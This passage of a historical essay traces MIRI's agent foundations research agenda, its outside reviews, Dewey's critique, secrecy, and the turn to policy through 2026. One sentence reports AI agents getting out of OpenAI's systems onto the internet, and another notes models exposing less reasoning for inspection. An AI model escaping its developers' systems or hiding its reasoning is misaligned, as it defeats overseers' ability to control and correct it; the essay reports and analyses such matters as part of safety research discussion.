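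Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. On the whole, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and said a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

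The advisors generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to reducing the risks from advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

One paper did impress its reviewers. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written software for the reasoning a program would need to trust a proof checker that trusts another proof checker, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was unexcited about it as safety research because they expected AI systems to rely mainly on heuristics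 and use logic only where it helped.

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares estimated an 8 percent chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers on logical uncertainty good, and a 20 percent chance for another. If the warning was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, since good and bad work would both have received them. But donors would then have hardly any way to tell good work from bad. The reception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper also suggests that outsiders could recognize quality in this field without long conversations.

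No outside academic reviewed MIRI's best work, logical induction. It was the fifth result, but MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it after a presentation. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares agreed that two of the papers under review were not particularly compelling on their own. One presented a method that respected logical relations and the other a method that learned patterns, and the simplest versions of the two seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, so MIRI (2016) had some reason to regard the papers as more important steps than the reviewers did.

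Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem and to support a wider range of approaches.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave far more. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the area. It was still skeptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. It had become more confident only that MIRI's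 research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which is enough to justify a grant but is much less than Soares had claimed for the work.

### Dewey's critique and Soares's reply

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and had spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, gave his own view of its largest part, highly reliable agent design, in 2017. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI system should reason. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless some description of how it worked made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide such a description.

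Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at about 25 percent. He had found no case of anyone using a complete description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind. A practical system could only approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

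He was also troubled that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. He knew this could be misleading, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory even though he considered it a significant advance in philosophy. But some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to make a system accept correction, had won prominent supporters in AI, so poor communication seemed unlikely to be the whole explanation. Given both doubts, he estimated a 20 percent chance that the theory would significantly help people build aligned systems if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work.

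The figure fell to 10 percent when Dewey took other research into account. He evidently expected that in about half the cases where the theory would have helped, something else would work instead. His preferred candidate was "learning to reason from humans", which means training a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Drawing on Christiano's work, Dewey thought that the system would not need a perfect model of human judgment. Even a rough one would be enough for it to infer that people don't want it to kill them and that it should ask when unsure. He still favoured supporting some of MIRI's theoretical work, because few others would fund it and he thought a 10 percent chance was worth pursuing.

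Soares replied that he did not expect an advanced AI to be free of bugs or to come with a proof of safety. He was worried about early design decisions that look small but later make the system very hard to align. He compared them to the choice in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing the string's length at the beginning. That choice was still causing security holes decades later.

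He also thought designers would need to understand how a system reasons under logical uncertainty to direct that reasoning at the right problems. He denied that MIRI studied the subject to prevent some particular accident. He wanted theory like that of Bayes and Pearl, which helps engineers choose their tools and tell whether they are making progress. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using.

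Dewey's doubts about applicability look stronger in 2026 than when he wrote. The leading systems are trained neural networks, and their developers do not build them by approximating a logical inductor or functional decision theory. In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares said he thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first more easily than the advisors believed, but MIRI's research has not done so.

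Soares's analogy with Bayes also depends on designers choosing how a system reasons. They make fewer of those choices in a trained network, because training settles most of the details. Theory can still provide tests for the finished system. For instance, a researcher could ask a model for the probabilities of two incompatible outputs of a program and check that they add up to no more than 1. But that test relies only on the requirement of consistency, which philosophers had discussed since at least 1950, and not on the theorem about markets.

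Dewey's alternative has fared better, but not as well as he hoped. Developers do train models on human demonstrations and feedback. But his safeguard requires people to approve a model's reasoning as well as its results, and newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 need to write out less of their reasoning for people to inspect. Soares may therefore still be right that alignment is very hard without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, even if MIRI's theory does not supply that understanding.

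### Which problems can people hand over?

In 2015 Soares wanted people, not AI systems, to work on these problems, because an unreliable reasoner's flaws would also affect its work on reliable reasoning. AI systems now produce major proofs that a computer can check, as the Xena Project discusses in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to verify every step. Readers can accept a checked proof without trusting its author, even if the author has a motive to deceive.

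Someone who already had the definitions in *Logical Induction* could now ask an AI to prove that an unexploitable market exists, and could verify the proof with a proof checker. But checking the proof would not show whether the paper's definition of "exploit" was the right one. A trader might buy 10 shares at a low price and sell them at a high one, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes a profit every time, but the amount it might lose keeps growing, so by the paper's definition it does not exploit the market. Another definition might count it as an exploiter, and a checker would accept a valid proof using either definition.

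Self-trust is even easier to get wrong, because the obvious rule fails for some statements about the reasoner's own future beliefs. The rule is that a reasoner who learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 50 percent should give it at least 50 percent now. Suppose the statement says that its own later probability will be below 50 percent. A reasoner who learns that the later probability will be at least 50 percent should then conclude that the statement is false. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the rule is therefore undesirable, as well as untrue of logical inductors, and they proved a subtler one that allows for such paradoxes. Someone who asked a machine for rules of self-trust without seeing this problem might well have asked for the wrong theorem.

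People can at least read the definitions in "Logical Induction", which take up about seven of its more than 120 pages. To judge them, Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties one might expect of a good reasoner, many of them from earlier writers. They designed their procedure to have two, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and proved that ten more followed. Today an AI could probably do much of that proving, with a checker to catch its mistakes. Under Soares's filter, mathematicians now have less reason to prove such theorems themselves, but someone still has to decide which properties belong on the list.

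## How MIRI's strategy changed after 2015

In May 2016, ten months after Soares's essay, MIRI added a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In it, Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues said they were motivated by the rapid progress of machine learning. Neural networks had recently learned to play many Atari games and helped beat a champion at Go, and Taylor and colleagues expected people to trust such systems with larger decisions.

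"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016) leaves highly reliable agent design to the first agenda and takes up that agenda's two smaller topics, error tolerance and value specification, as eight problems for machine learning. One, which is close to the diamond problem, is how to make a system pursue a goal about the state of the world and not just about its sensor readings. Another, mild optimization, is how to make a system stop once it has achieved its goal fairly well, instead of spending ever more resources on tiny improvements.

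The first problem on their list is how a system can recognize that its training examples leave a question open. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old parable about an army's neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that its training examples included no Soviet tanks under clouds, and ask about such cases. Existing methods couldn't do this reliably enough. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 percent of the time, provided that new cases resemble the old. The other 5 percent matters because one mistake by a powerful system could be a catastrophe.

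Taylor and colleagues also considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing something it could discover. Cannell's proposal to raise AIs in simulated worlds is unsatisfactory by this standard because it relies on the AIs being unaware of their creators.

Many of the new agenda's eight problems already interested the wider machine-learning community, whereas Soares had been stricter about avoiding crowded problems. MIRI presented the new agenda as an addition to the older one, which Taylor and colleagues called valuable.

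### Unpublished research and deconfusion

In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new projects, which it explained publicly in November 2018. It wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains deep learning systems through many small adjustments. The new method would be just as general, but people could understand from the start how it worked. MIRI did not expect to match deep learning in speed or efficiency. The staff built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language suited to mathematical reasoning about code.

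MIRI changed its strategy partly because the new work was easier to hire for. Agent foundations research had needed a rare kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work, and MIRI now had the money to hire them. MIRI also wanted to move faster, because many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing and thought that general AI built with hard-to-interpret methods would probably end in catastrophe.

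MIRI described the purpose of both its old and new research as *deconfusion*, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI gave the example of infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 is 0. This confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but students today can avoid the mistake by learning the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians worked out.

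On this account, logical induction was an achievement because people could now write down a sensible rule for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts, which they had been unable to do before. It didn't matter that machine-learning researchers had no use for the result. This claim is more modest than the one Soares made in 2015, and harder to test. MIRI acknowledged that, for the moment, the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

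MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. Under the new policy, they would stay inside MIRI unless somebody deliberately decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's main worry was that a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it could not tell whether its own insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the square root of something between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to share. Nobody can classify pictures with probability theory alone, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning.

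Secrecy also had a psychological benefit. Researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment harder and to reduce outside criticism and donations, but thought the research would go faster overall.

### "Largely failed"

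In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgment that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the underlying theory was flawed. Part of the problem was that the work was too slow. He wrote that alignment research has a deadline, and that if work is slow enough it is better to give up and try something else. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or began new experiments.

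Because MIRI had published so little of the work, outsiders could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was right. The project was also expensive. MIRI spent about $7.7 million in 2020, more than four times what it spent in 2015, though some of that paid for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

Soares was writing about the projects that began in 2017. MIRI's work on agent foundations was continuing, as a MIRI employee had to explain to some readers who thought he had given up on it. MIRI picked two new theories in that tradition as its most interesting public research of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames replace AIXI's fixed boundary between agent and environment with one that depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with agents whose hypotheses may all be false. An agent like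 AIXI divides its confidence among its hypotheses, which makes sense only if at least one of them is roughly right, and an agent smaller than its world can't assume that.

### Policy before research

MIRI did not find a research plan to replace the failed one. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that its new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but that it opened by stating that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem.

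The main change came in 2023, when Malo Bourgon became chief executive and *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) said that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Bourgon explained the reasons in a strategy update in January 2024. Policy now came first, and MIRI sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep reckless actors from getting it. Communications work would support that aim, and research would continue at a lower priority. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba described the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide.

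Two developments had changed the leaders' minds. One was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was more impressive than some of them had expected, and it made them think that dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52.

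The other development was the public's reaction. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking the participants, including Bourgon, for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan that it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

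The notes to the update include a dissent from someone who agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought that research was its greater strength in the longer term and that it should hire more empirical researchers. The dissenter suggested that MIRI could use agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and address its arguments to government scientists and AI companies instead of the general public. The dissenter did not expect much success with regulation in the next one to three years.

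That forecast has been fairly accurate. Nearly three years later there is no halt, and in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a treaty, said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), which quotes him, also shows the campaign gaining support among the companies the dissenter wanted to reach. Anthropic had just written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

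### The team's departure

At the end of June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. MIRI said in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds. They decided against both, though they praised the work.

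Abram Demski, one of the researchers, described the same events more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. He had spent much of the first half of the year dealing with the decision and then applying for grants, and he was now asking readers to fund him directly. He planned to keep working on the problem of successors, which he framed as when one intelligence can justifiably trust another. An answer might show when an AI would preserve its own safety properties as it modified itself, and when people could trust an AI.

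Demski had also come to doubt the value of secret research. There was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen if they came up with a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. He thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, whereas MIRI had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed it up. Neither he nor MIRI had measured the effect, but the fate of the 2017 projects suggests that any speed-up was too small to matter.

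The newsletter also appeared on LessWrong as *MIRI updates*, and a commenter there was surprised that MIRI would not even sponsor the team. A halt is valuable because of what people do with the extra time, so an organization that wants one should also want somebody working on the problems that need solving in the meantime. Another commenter calculated the value of a delay as its length multiplied by the rate of useful insights, so ten extra years with no useful insights would be worth nothing.

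Someone on MIRI's side replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. The writer was glad that work on agent foundations existed, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. This answers the charge that MIRI had forgotten about research, but leaves open who would pay for agent foundations work, which few funders had ever supported.

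Some of the team's sympathizers thought the separation might be healthy, because an independent group could raise its own money and set its own agenda, and wouldn't have to answer for MIRI's politics. One had drafted an open letter against the separation, arguing that the research should be ready for a time when AI could help with it, but changed their mind after talking to the team.

### MIRI and agent foundations since 2025

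MIRI now spends most of its effort arguing for claims that Soares's essay assumed. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. That winter MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. Its $6 million target matched the highest of its five targets in 2015, but the money was for different work. The budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment work.

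MIRI's governance team has drafted the treaty it wants. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use existing safe AI applications. According to MIRI, the team had six more papers at a machine-learning conference workshop in 2026, and MIRI's writers started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy to attract readers who don't yet worry about extinction.

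In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a video meant for cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objected that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone. The emotional appeal may convince viewers that extinction is bad, but they already believed that. The criticism is fair because MIRI's case has always rested on a chain of argument, although a short film may only need to direct people to where they can read that argument.

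MIRI's sense of urgency has grown. In *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Soares, now MIRI's president, reportedly thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). In a post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how AI agents had got out of OpenAI's systems and onto the internet over the summer. MIRI cites such incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI executives and more than a thousand employees, as signs that the global conversation has begun.

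Agent foundations research has had less support. Supporters of the former team set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for funding on behalf of several members, but one of them reported in the *MIRI updates* discussion that it had received only relatively small amounts. The researchers were mostly applying for grants individually, and the field still lacked an institutional home.

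The idea of laying foundations in advance has since found support outside MIRI. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants to define safety properties precisely and then invent mechanisms that provably have them. RESI argues, much as Soares did, that tests can find failures but can't rule out a whole class of them. Its founders have already turned vague concepts into exact definitions and working tools in cryptography. Cryptography is a closer precedent than Soares's example of chess, because cryptographers, like AI safety researchers, have to plan for an intelligent opponent. RESI also wants working demonstrations in real systems, and it treats proofs of impossibility as useful results. It isn't a continuation of MIRI's agenda, and its mechanisms are still mostly plans.

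### Wrong, late or outbid

MIRI could have retreated from theory because its 2015 argument was wrong, because too little time remained, or because other work had become more promising. It has mostly given the last two reasons. Better prospects elsewhere explain the move to engineering in 2017, and both reasons explain the move to policy. MIRI also cited the shortage of time when it parted with the team. It has never disowned the 2015 argument, although Soares conceded in 2018 that people could reach general AI without the theory.

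MIRI's leaders must also have come to think less of the research, because shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a successful halt would make agent foundations worth funding again, and MIRI, which was campaigning for a halt, would have had good reason to keep the team together at little cost. One reason may be that, according to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human minds and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. In 2015, by contrast, Soares had selected problems on which present-day mathematicians could make progress.

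He had also presented the approach as useful whether advanced AI came soon or late. A finished theory may be useful in either case, but whether anyone finishes it in time depends on when advanced AI arrives. None of his filters covered how long a solution would take, and by 2020 one of his complaints about the work that had followed was that it was slow. Dewey's estimate of a 10 percent chance that the theory would help also left out timing, because he assumed that the theory would mature. If the chance of its maturing in time were one in four, Dewey's figure would fall to 2.5 percent.
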